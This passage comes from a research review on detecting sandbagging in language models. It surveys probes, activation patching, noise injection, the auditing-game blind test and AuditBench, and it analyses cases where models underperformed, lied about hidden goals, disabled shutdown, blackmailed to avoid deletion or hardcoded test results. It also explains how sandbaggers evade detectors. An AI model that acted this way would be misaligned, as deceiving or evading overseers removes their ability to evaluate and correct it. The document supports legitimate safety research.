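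The results support the correction better than they support the rule. The layer with the strongest write predicted the layer where a graft worked best fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. But in Tan and colleagues' individual results, grafts still worked at layers after the estimated commit in 13 of the 28 successful runs, although the rule predicts failure there. In three password-locked Mistral models, grafts worked only at layers 11 or 12 past the estimated commit. Either the method for finding the commit is unreliable in these runs, or later layers still use the signal after the first commit.

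### Other places where withholding shows up

*How Language Models Learn to Deceive* reports a mechanism that looks much more like late suppression. Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B to fail multiple-choice evaluations. In the fine-tuned models, attention heads detect that the prompt is an evaluation, neurons in MLP layers then lower the score of the right answer, and the output diverges from that of an honest run. The neurons specialize by letter. For example, one is active when the right answer is B and lowers the score of B. Silencing three MLP layers raised accuracy on evaluations by 79 percentage points and preserved accuracy in ordinary use. The mechanism appeared 69 percent of the way through the layers in both models.

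A model of the same size that only follows an instruction to underperform seems to work differently. In an independent experiment on Gemma 2 2B, removing a single direction from the attention output of layer 12 raised the number of right answers from 19 to 23 out of 40, without lowering it in the honest condition. The experimenter then split the direction into a part associated with being evaluated and a part associated with the explicit instruction to fail. Removing the evaluation part restored three right answers out of 40, and removing the other part restored none. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but it suggests that the layer may represent the evaluation setting more than any decision to withhold right answers.

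Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for a pattern spread over the whole model. They treated each attention head as a point in a network and linked two heads if their outputs varied together across 400 questions. They then grouped heads that were closely linked in the honest condition. When they gave the models an incentive to answer wrongly, the heads had fewer links within these groups. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head's links to its own group fell from 7.0 to 5.9 percent of all its possible links. This share fell in all four models, which had 20 to 70 billion parameters, under each of four ways of forming the groups.

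The drops ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24. Silencing the heads that had lost the most links recovered more right answers than silencing random heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish a causal relationship between the network and sandbagging. Because they defined the groups in the honest condition, any large change of task might also loosen the groups. A prompt that asks for something unusual but gives no reason to withhold answers would be a better comparison than a reworded honest prompt.

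Probes give the least consistent results about location. One exploratory experiment trained them on 32 pairs of prompts, one warning that the model's deployment depended on not seeming too capable and the other asking the same question casually. The best probe read layer 30 of 32 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, and layer 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. These probes classified 90 to 96 percent of prompts correctly. But the labels recorded which prompt the model had received, not whether it underperformed, so a probe could succeed by detecting the warning, which would explain how layer 4 could be enough in Gemma. A probe trained on Gemma was right only 60 percent of the time on Qwen, and one trained on Qwen did no better than chance on Gemma.

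When a model reasons in writing, the decision to withhold can also be in the text. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 questions that a model answered correctly under a normal prompt and wrongly under one designed to induce sandbagging. In 99.3 percent of these cases the written reasoning showed signs of sandbagging, and replacing it with the reasoning from the normal run restored the right answer. The substituted reasoning probably contains much of the answer, so this does not prove that the model could still have worked it out from that point. If the decision came earlier in the text, the layers at the final token may show nothing unusual, as with an early mistake in a long solution.

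### Models told to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama-2-70B whether simple statements were true or false, prompting it either to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that a much smaller model could judge confidently, so ignorance was an unlikely cause of errors. The large model's accuracy reached 95 percent or more with an honest prompt and was less than 5 percent with the best lying prompts.

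They trained probes to detect whether a statement was true while the model was answering honestly, then applied them while it was lying. Some probes still reached about 90 percent accuracy in the early and middle layers, but after about layer 23, many fell as low as 10 percent. Accuracy that far below chance means the probes could still separate true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. The model seems to have computed whether each statement was true and then flipped the result.

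Activation patching pointed to the same depth. Copying attention outputs at layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying one raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. Copying the outputs of only the 46 most important heads, fewer than 1 percent of the model's heads, raised accuracy on scientific facts to 83 percent. Copying in the other direction made an honest run lie, reducing accuracy on the same facts from 96 to about 20 percent. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so the flip came less than a third of the way through.

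*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a later study, suggests that a lying model may prepare the lie itself in the middle layers. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia, then applied the logit lens at the contentless formatting tokens between the question and the reply. At middle and late layers, the lens showed candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Layers 10 to 15 mattered most for lying. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen for their effect on lying, reduced false answers to about the rate of the model's ordinary mistakes. An investigator might therefore see a choice between wrong answers, rather than see "Canberra" gain probability and then be overtaken by a lie.

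*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) proposes that the change comes late, when the model selects the token to write. Its probes predicted whether the model would write "True" or "False" most accurately at about layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, under both honest and deceptive instructions. This evidence fits an early flip at least as well, because if a probe can predict the false output at layer 14, later layers may only be passing on an output that was already determined.

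The table arranges these findings by depth.

| Model | Behavior | Where it shows up | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Warned against seeming capable | Best probe, layer 4 of 42 | 10% |
| Llama-2-70B | Told to lie | Patching, layers 19–23 of 80 | 24–29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Told to lie | Silencing, layers 10–15 of 32 | 31–47% |
| Llama-3-8B | Password-locked | Grafts, layers 11–19 of 32 | 34–59% |
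| Qwen2.5 7B | Warned against seeming capable | Best probe, layer 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Told to underperform | Removing a direction, layer 12 of 26 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B | Fine-tuned to fail evaluations | Suppressing neurons | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | Warned against seeming capable | Best probe, layer 30 of 32 | 94% |

The methods measure different things, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, deliberate wrong answers can leave traces in almost any layer, and the depth of an error is weak evidence about whether the model withheld the right answer.

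### Planted withholding beside ordinary errors

Late suppression in ordinary errors shares several features with planted withholding, and the differences do not all run in the expected direction.

| Feature | Planted withholding | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is readable in earlier layers | Yes in Llama-2-70B when it lies, but unnecessary in models that always pick the same letter | Yes for most miscounted letters |
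| Depth at which the right answer loses | From about a quarter to two thirds of the way through, where researchers have traced it | Mostly the last few layers, for miscounted letters and forbidden words |
| The model settles on an answer abruptly | Often | Often |
| Components lower the score of the right answer | Neurons specialized by letter | Counterweights, which do so even when the model is right |
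| One internal change restores right answers | In 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% | For 68 to 92% of failures in six selected cases |
| A cue in the prompt restores right answers | On nearly all questions at once | On particular questions |

If the right answer loses out only in the last layers, that could even count against withholding. In the errors that Datta and colleagues and Rana studied, the wrong word gained most of its lead in the last layers, while the best-documented flip in a lying model happened much earlier. Neither group of studies is large enough to establish a rule, and the password-locked Mistral models suggest that withholding can also happen late, since grafts worked in them only at layers 27 to 30 of 32.

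An abrupt commitment is not a sign of withholding, because ordinary models also commit abruptly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four such models on four multiple-choice tests, using 100 questions from each. The models settled on their answers abruptly, usually at the same layer on every test. In Qwen3-4B, the lens gave the right letter for 26 percent of commonsense questions just before layer 25, about what guessing would give, and for 87 percent at that layer.

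One of their results also gives a rate for late losses in a model that was not made to fail. On graduate-level questions, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right letter first at layer 23 for 41 of the 100 questions but answered only 32 correctly. It therefore lost at least 9 right answers after that layer, which is 13 percent of its 68 errors. Even if every withheld answer showed such a loss, the likelihood ratio for withholding would be at most 68/9, or about 7.6, so seeing a loss would raise a 1 percent chance of withholding to about 7 percent at most. The true ratio is probably lower, because 9 is the smallest number of losses that fits the totals, and a model that withholds an answer by committing early to a wrong letter would not show the loss at all. The ratio also comes from one model on one hard test, where some of the right letters at layer 23 were probably right by chance.

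Successful repair does not separate the two causes well either. The median recovery in the planted models was 96 percent, not far above the 68 to 92 percent of ordinary failures that silencing one MLP repaired in *Reachability Is Not Realization*. A graft's ability to repair wrong answers without damaging right ones looks more distinctive. Le and colleagues found this in password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas subtracting the minus direction from Llama's algebra broke nearly all of its correct minus signs. Part of this difference comes from the graft's design. The graft sets a coordinate to its average honest value, and in an honest run the coordinate is already near that value, so little changes.

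In the last row of the table, which shows the clearest difference, adding a password takes a planted model from failing almost every question to answering nearly as well as it can. The direction behind this change works across subjects. Le and colleagues fitted it on school science and used it to recover withheld answers on other subjects, including biology, and a stray association about one topic would not have such a wide effect. But the evidence of a general switch comes first from the model's behavior with and without the password, and the layers then show how the switch works.

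### The comparison that an investigator lacks

The axis in these experiments is the difference between an honest condition and a locked one. The researchers created both conditions, so they know which is which. An investigator trying to explain a wrong answer about the shortest day has only the failing condition. Le and colleagues say that getting a trustworthy honest reference is the hard part of applying their method outside the laboratory. Two examples from each condition were enough to recover 97 percent of the lost accuracy in two models. When they tried to do without the password altogether, they recovered only about 28 percent on hazardous subjects.

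Finding a prompt that brings out right answers would not solve the problem, because subtracting the average state in any failing condition from the average in any successful one gives an axis, whatever caused the failure. For example, Llama-3.1-8B compares 9.11 and 9.8 wrongly in one prompt format and correctly in another. An investigator could call the successful format "honest", compute an axis from the difference and perhaps find a layer where a graft corrects the answer, but this would not make the original error deliberate. Tan and colleagues tested grafts only on models with planted locks, so it is unknown how often ordinary errors would produce a similar axis and window. Without that rate, an investigator can't convert a successful graft into odds that the model is withholding.

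The axis also may not represent an intention. In a password-locked model, the two conditions differ in whether the prompt contains a password as well as in whether the model withholds answers. Tan and colleagues took attention outputs from a run with a password and inserted them into a locked run, and a wrong password in the same format restored the ability as fully as the right one. The axis could simply reflect the presence of something like a password, which the model has learned to associate with right answers.

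Le and colleagues found that the axes for different kinds of sandbagging mostly don't resemble each other, which is evidence against a general representation of withholding. The axis from instructed sandbagging was almost perpendicular to the one from password training, and a graft along the first recovered none of the ability that the password had locked. Used as a detector, an axis separated honest from withheld answers almost perfectly on a new subject, but on a different kind of sandbagging its average AUROC was 0.42, ranging from 0 to 1 across training runs. A detector built from a model organism may therefore miss a model that came to sandbag in some other way.

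A matched control, a comparison model with the same errors or the same kind of training but no planted motive, would help show what such a detector responds to. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, so a signal in a fine-tuned sandbagger may come from the training instead of the sandbagging. For a password lock, one control might switch between two harmless styles of answer depending on the password, and another might make the same mistakes with or without it. Blind tests such as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) control for something else, the investigator's knowledge of which model has the planted behavior.

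Even a perfect comparison between the honest and locked conditions would not settle the model's motive. A model told to answer wrongly is obeying when it does so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes this point about the experiment that gave sandbagging its name, in which the prompt told the model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. The model readily answered them correctly under other instructions. A model can also be obeying when it suppresses a right answer. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) found a circuit of 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs that Llama-2 uses to avoid a correct word when the prompt forbids it. These models do what the prompt's writer intended, so their wrong answers are not goal failures.

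Password-locked and reward-trained models come closer. Their users presumably want right answers, the models can give them, and training has disposed the models to do something else, which meets the definition of a goal failure. But the researchers supplied both the disposition and the cue that triggers it. A model can learn to pick a wrong letter when a password is missing without representing any consequence of failing, whereas a model that answers wrongly in order to avoid retraining would have to connect its answer with what the developers might do next.

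## Blind tests of telling withheld ability from missing ability

When an unfamiliar model scores low on a test, an investigator has to decide whether it can't do better or won't. In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic reported a blind test of whether investigators could tell the difference, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged (underperformed on purpose). A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and a referee enforced the rules.

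### The auditing game

Each sandbagging model had a password that had to raise its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The benign models could score no more than 5 points below the models the red team had made them from. The researchers needed this second rule because, if further training had made a benign model much worse, they would have had no reliable way to verify that it had lost an ability rather than hidden it.

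The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, so that the blue team could not treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging. The table gives the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after the rules allowed it to train the models.

| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 92% | 92% |
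| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and had Baobab's habits | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team had the models' weights, transcripts and scores, and could compare the models with an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B it knew to be benign. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second. To win, it had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50 percent. The researchers think this rule probably led the blue team to exaggerate its estimates.

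The blue team lost both phases. In the first, it suspected Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, and all three benign models, and it reported that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy. In the second, it suspected Cedar but no longer Oak, along with every benign model except Maple. The likelihood ratios were 0.5 and 0.75, so the team's suspicion was, if anything, evidence that a model was benign, though five models are far too few to estimate such rates. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and accused no benign model.

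### Transcripts, prompts and direct questions

Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, led to most of the mistakes in the first phase. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, although Cedar was withholding right answers on many tests.

Some ordinary errors looked like withheld ability. An AI agent that compared transcripts took Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on the science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for about half marks. The blue team suspected Yew of withholding ability when it did badly and kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was actually the trusted reference model with inert layers added, but those layers made it look like a larger model, so the blue team had expected more of it.

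The blue team also reran the tests with sample answers in the prompt and with 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, hoping that sandbaggers would improve more than benign models. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking exercises, so the blue team suspected it. But benign models often gained as much, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

Attempts to make the models incriminate themselves also failed, because sandbaggers did so no more often than benign models. *Did you lie?* (2026) shows that direct questions can mislead. Its researchers asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, falsely answered yes to 3. Llama-3.1-8B, from which the team had made Yew, falsely answered yes to 6.

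### Probes that the blue team did not trust

The best evidence in the first phase came from linear probes on the models' layers, but the blue team gave it little weight. The team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with true or false statements, and trained the probes to tell the two conditions apart. It trained them on a middle layer and the final layer, but relied mainly on the final one in case the red team had changed only the last few layers.

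On Cedar, both probes gave high deception scores across many tests. In the researchers' analysis after the game, Cedar also scored higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password, and higher than the original Llama-3.3-70B. The difference remained after they controlled for whether each answer was right, so the probes were not simply detecting mistakes. Traces of fine-tuning cannot fully explain the difference either, because Cedar's weights were the same with and without the password. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

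The blue team had good reasons for doubt during the game. Baobab's double negatives and repeated options set off the probes, and the blue team saw this but could not cleanly remove the effect to examine what remained. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of harmless conversations. The researchers found only after the game that the difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set.

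To validate a probe, the blue team told a model to sandbag and checked whether the deception score rose as accuracy fell. Oak's final-layer probe failed this check, and the blue team rightly disregarded it. Passing would have been only modestly reassuring, because Le and colleagues found that the directions for instructed and password-locked sandbagging were almost perpendicular.

After the game, the researchers trained new probes on transcripts in which Llama-3.1-8B followed either ordinary instructions or instructions to sandbag. The new probes were about as useful as the deception probes. Their scores for Cedar were raised on the hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe but not on the reasoning test, where Cedar was also sandbagging. Their scores did not distinguish Oak with its password from Oak without it.

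The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders. Features associated with hedging and programming errors tended to be more prominent in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama-3.3-70B. But the original model's most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. A blue team that saw this feature in a suspect model might have taken it as a sign of sandbagging.

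### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution written by Claude Opus, a stronger model. A model can learn little from one example, so a large gain suggests that it already had most of the ability. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, which convinced the blue team that it was sandbagging.

The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on demonstrations of the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by 13 points, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much ability Oak had been withholding.

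Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 percent because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the demonstrated moves.

The blue team hoped to spot a sandbagger by its improvement on tests it had not trained on. Cedar improved on such tests, but so did the trusted model, which gained 10 points on reasoning after training on a programming example. Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task, showed almost no such improvement.

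The researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, because it was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A model that improves after this training counts as capable in the sense Shah and colleagues used in 2022, whether it was sandbagging or was a benign model that needed an example before it could use what it had learned. Improvement is therefore evidence that the model could have done better, but much weaker evidence about why it didn't.

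### What internal tools added to other audits

A human blue team can't repeat a game once it knows the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent, which could audit the same models many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

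With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best additional tool, also black-box, used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

The five internal tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much they helped depended on how the suspect model had learned its behavior and how strongly it had been trained not to confess. The tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents describing the behavior and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Steering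 toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

Internal evidence sometimes showed the agent which subject to investigate. Sparse-autoencoder features about governance helped it succeed in 8 of 16 audits of a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Its features indicated the right subject, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior.

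AuditBench tests whether an investigator can identify a disposition, which is easier than deciding whether a disposition or an inability caused an error. Every model had a planted behavior, so the results don't measure how often an investigator would falsely accuse a benign model. The behavior closest to withholding an ability was keeping information from users who might harm animals, out of concern for animal welfare. The investigator agent identified this behavior in 60 of 64 audits using chat alone.

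### Random noise in the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* proposed a test in 2024 that adds random noise to a model's weights. If the model is already performing as well as it can, the noise should lower its score. If it is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever lowers the score before destroying the underlying ability, so the score may rise. The test requires neither probes nor correct demonstrations.

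The researchers added random numbers from a bell curve to the weights, raising the curve's standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated this five times and calculated the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models answering normally, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. Mistral Large, which underperformed after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment, went from about 67 percent to 100 percent on 30 math problems.

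Part of such a gain can come from making answers random. The highest ratio, 10.3, was for Phi-3-medium on multiple-choice school science. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so the model must have started below 10 percent. Guessing at random among four options would give about 25 percent, so noise that only made the model guess would have produced a ratio of at least 2.5.

The comparison also leaves out models that lack the ability, which is the case that matters most here. The models answering normally were capable and trying to do well. Suppose a model knows nothing about a 100-question test with four options per question, and its noisy versions behave like 500 independent guessers. The luckiest would score about 38 percent, for a ratio of about 1.5, which is higher than several of the sandbaggers' ratios. The effect would be smaller in practice because real noisy versions resemble one another,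 but a rising score is still weaker evidence of withheld ability when the model starts near chance.

The method did less well on the models from the auditing game. When the game's researchers tried it afterward, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well, with standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets of ratios follow bell curves, a ratio above the midpoint of 1.066 would occur in about 60 percent of the sandbagging cases and 36 percent of the others, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Seeing such a result would raise a 1 percent chance of sandbagging to about 1.7 percent. Noise often improved Cedar's scores even when the model had its password.

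Noise may be even less useful for judging single answers. In a preliminary experiment, the experimenter told Llama-3.1-8B to sandbag on questions it could answer under honest instructions. The experimenter then used two methods to decide whether the model had withheld the right answer. The first compared its answers under the two sets of instructions, and the second checked whether noise restored the right answer. The two methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions. Labeling every question as withheld would have agreed with the first method on 100.

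### What a probe may be detecting instead

The same experiment looked for a direction in the layers that separates prompts about a test from prompts about ordinary use. The direction at layer 24 worked best on wording like that of its training examples, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on new wording, apparently because it had learned particular phrases. The direction at layer 12 still scored 0.90 on new wording.

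Even where the direction detected a test, it predicted which questions the model would get wrong on purpose only about as well as chance at every layer the experimenter checked. Adding or subtracting the direction at layer 12 changed accuracy by less than 2 points, and some random directions had as large an effect. The intervention was weak, so a stronger one might have changed accuracy more.

Fine-tuning can mislead a probe in a similar way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), later an ICLR 2026 paper, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, the researchers averaged the difference between the two models' states at the middle layer:

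$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\right].$$

Adding this difference back to a fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text like its training material. One model, which had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI investigator that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes also weakened the intended behavior.

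Detectors that respond to such traces can appear to detect sandbagging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a large anomaly in the activations of a Gemma-2 model fine-tuned to sandbag when it answers ordinary multiple-choice questions, and presents this as a way to tell intentional underperformance from lack of ability. For that interpretation to hold, a model that similar training had simply made worse at such questions should not show the anomaly.

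*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* shows why a blind test needs harmless controls with similar training. The researchers trained small models to fail math problems when the prompt announced an audit, and gave control models similar training with correct answers. A probe trained to tell a sandbagger from the original model also flagged at least 99 percent of the examples from two harmless controls. Even if the probe caught every sandbagger, it would flag sandbaggers only about 1.01 times as often as those controls.

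Training the probe against a matched control fixed this for one pair of models, which the probe separated perfectly. On three new pairs, trained the same way from different random starting points, its AUROC was 0.16, 0.13 and 0.49. The researchers then trained probes on four pairs at a time and tested them on the fifth, requiring an AUROC of at least 0.9 and at most 10 percent false positives. The probes met this standard for one of the five pairs, or two when the training included three kinds of harmless control. The sandbagging training had not worked in one of the five pairs, so a probe could fairly be expected to succeed on only four.

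One of the harmless controls changed the format of its answers when the prompt announced an audit, with almost no effect on accuracy. Two of the four probes tried on this model flagged those answers. These two probes were apparently detecting a change of behavior during an audit, whether or not the model was withholding anything.

A probe may also depend on a model stating its intentions. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* reports that Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (2025), found that the AUROC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intent in text. If a model writes that it should answer incorrectly, a probe may detect little more than a person could by reading the sentence.

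Activation oracles have a similar weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many of their apparent successes could come from paraphrasing the text near an activation rather than reading anything deeper. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* describes work by Prateek Agarwal and Divy Agarwal (2026), who found that these oracles could detect sandbagging induced by a prompt but gave only a weak signal on a fine-tuned sandbagger. Agarwal and Agarwal had no matched honest model, so they could not tell whether the weak signal came from the sandbagging or from the fine-tuning.

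### The same action by mistake and by design

A stricter comparison would use two models that take the same bad action for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a pair in which M acts from a misaligned motive and M′ makes a mistake. An investigative method passes if its report on M persuades an independent judge that the action was intentional, while its report on M′ does not.

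The essay reports a rough version of this test, which it calls hacky. An AI assistant had to repay a friend whose email address contained the name "thompson". M also had a hidden task, to send money to a nearly identical address with "thompsom" in it. To create M′, the researchers had a model carry out only the honest task, then changed every "thompson" in its record to "thompsom". In both records the money goes to the same address, but only M had instructions to divert it. The researchers created the two cases with prompts and edited text, so the cases differ in the text rather than in what the models had learned.

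*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison using layers. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, then applied a probe that combined information from six layers. They had trained the probe on a large collection of conversations, mostly ones in which a false statement contradicted something earlier in the text. It separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31. For this kind of lie, a positive result would raise a 1 percent starting probability of lying to about 24 percent.

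A further test makes traces of fine-tuning a less likely explanation. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers and only 2 percent of its denials to free customers, even though the weights and the subject were the same in both cases.

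The result was much weaker for the sandbagger, the one of their eight models that had learned to underperform at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, rising to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal. Reading the layers also added little beyond a simpler measure, the probability the model gave to an admission relative to a denial when asked whether it had told the truth. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for that measure and 0.908 for the probe.

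This comparison tests whether a model lies about a goal, so it differs from the proposed design, in which two models take the same action and only one does so by mistake. The auditing game was closer to that design in one respect, because Cedar could have done better and Llama-3.1-8B could not. The deception probes generally gave Cedar higher scores. But the two models did not have to give the same wrong answers, and they differed in size and training.

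A layer-level version of the test for the planet question would need two models that both answer Mercury, one that never learned about Jupiter's day and one that learned about it but withholds the knowledge. Kaleem's birthplace experiment included a model that was never taught the facts and others that suppressed facts they had learned, but the suppressed models had no motive to fail. The investigators would also need to work blind. They would need to test their method on several independently trained pairs, because the probe that perfectly separated one sandbagger from its control did no better than chance on the next three pairs.

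## How investigators have explained failures of frontier models

Researchers who build a model organism know what they trained into it, so they can check their explanations of its behavior against that. Investigators can't do this when a commercial model does something alarming that nobody trained it to do. They have mostly relied on what the model writes and how it responds to changes in its situation, though in a few cases laboratories have also examined the model's internals.

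### Changing the situation to test a motive

*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for possible explanations of its behavior. They then change the prompt or the environment in a way that should alter the behavior if one explanation is right but not if another is. They also look for agreement between independent tests.

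An experiment by Aditya and Gerson shows why investigators need to do more than read a model's written reasoning. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email pitching a company to investors. A legal review among the company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding its concerns to the email. It never blew the whistle when Aditya and Gerson replaced the review with mundane text.

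Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35 percent, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. Ethical concern therefore looks like the main motive, but the rate also depended on who would receive the email. It was 88 percent for the company's board, 29 percent for a reporter, 23 percent for a regulator and 11 percent for landlords, which suggests that the recipient's financial stake mattered too. The model's justifications included many motives at once, and ethics was not the most common one.

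Aditya and Gerson brought the rate close to zero, about 3 percent, only by removing several factors together. Some factors had a visible effect only once stronger ones were gone. Changing one part of a prompt at a time can therefore miss a cause, as can patching one activation at a time.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations. In one case, models working on math problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18 percent after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

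A model that misreads its situation can also appear deceitful. The essay recounts a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model made up web search results after researchers inserted false, defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had apparently mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model. It had been trained to ignore such text.

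The essay's ten cases were chosen to show that benign explanations exist, so they don't show how often alarming behavior in general has one. A benign explanation may also be partial. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 still blackmailed people in nearly one in five runs without the instruction about goals.

### A low math score from a misread document

In one of the ten cases, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withheld its ability on a math test. The test environment contained documentation about R1's deployment, including what would happen if it scored too well. The researchers found that R1 often interpreted this documentation as an instruction to underperform. Without that finding, an investigator might suspect that R1 was protecting its chances of deployment.

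The essay suggests that reinforcement learning may encourage this reading. In training environments, the documents a model finds are usually there because they matter to the task. A model trained this way could easily take a surprising document about test scores as a hint about what the testers want.

R1's low score is hard to classify as a failure of either capability or goals. R1 had the mathematical ability, and it was not pursuing an aim of its own when it mistook the document for an instruction. The error resembles misreading "day" as "year" in the planet question, except that R1 misread the task itself. On that view, the low score reflects a capability failure in understanding the situation rather than in mathematics.

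This case is a serious problem for inferring motives from a model's layers. A model that wrongly believes it was told to fail should look much like one that really was. A perfect detector of withheld answers would correctly flag R1, but the investigator would still be wrong about why it withheld them.

Testers could separate the two explanations by adding to the prompt that the document is not an instruction and that they want R1's best effort. R1's score should then recover if it had misread the document, but if it was protecting its deployment, it would still have a reason to fail. A recovery would not completely rule out the second explanation, since a clear instruction might outweigh a weak preference for being deployed.

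### A blocked commit and a disposition to avoid work

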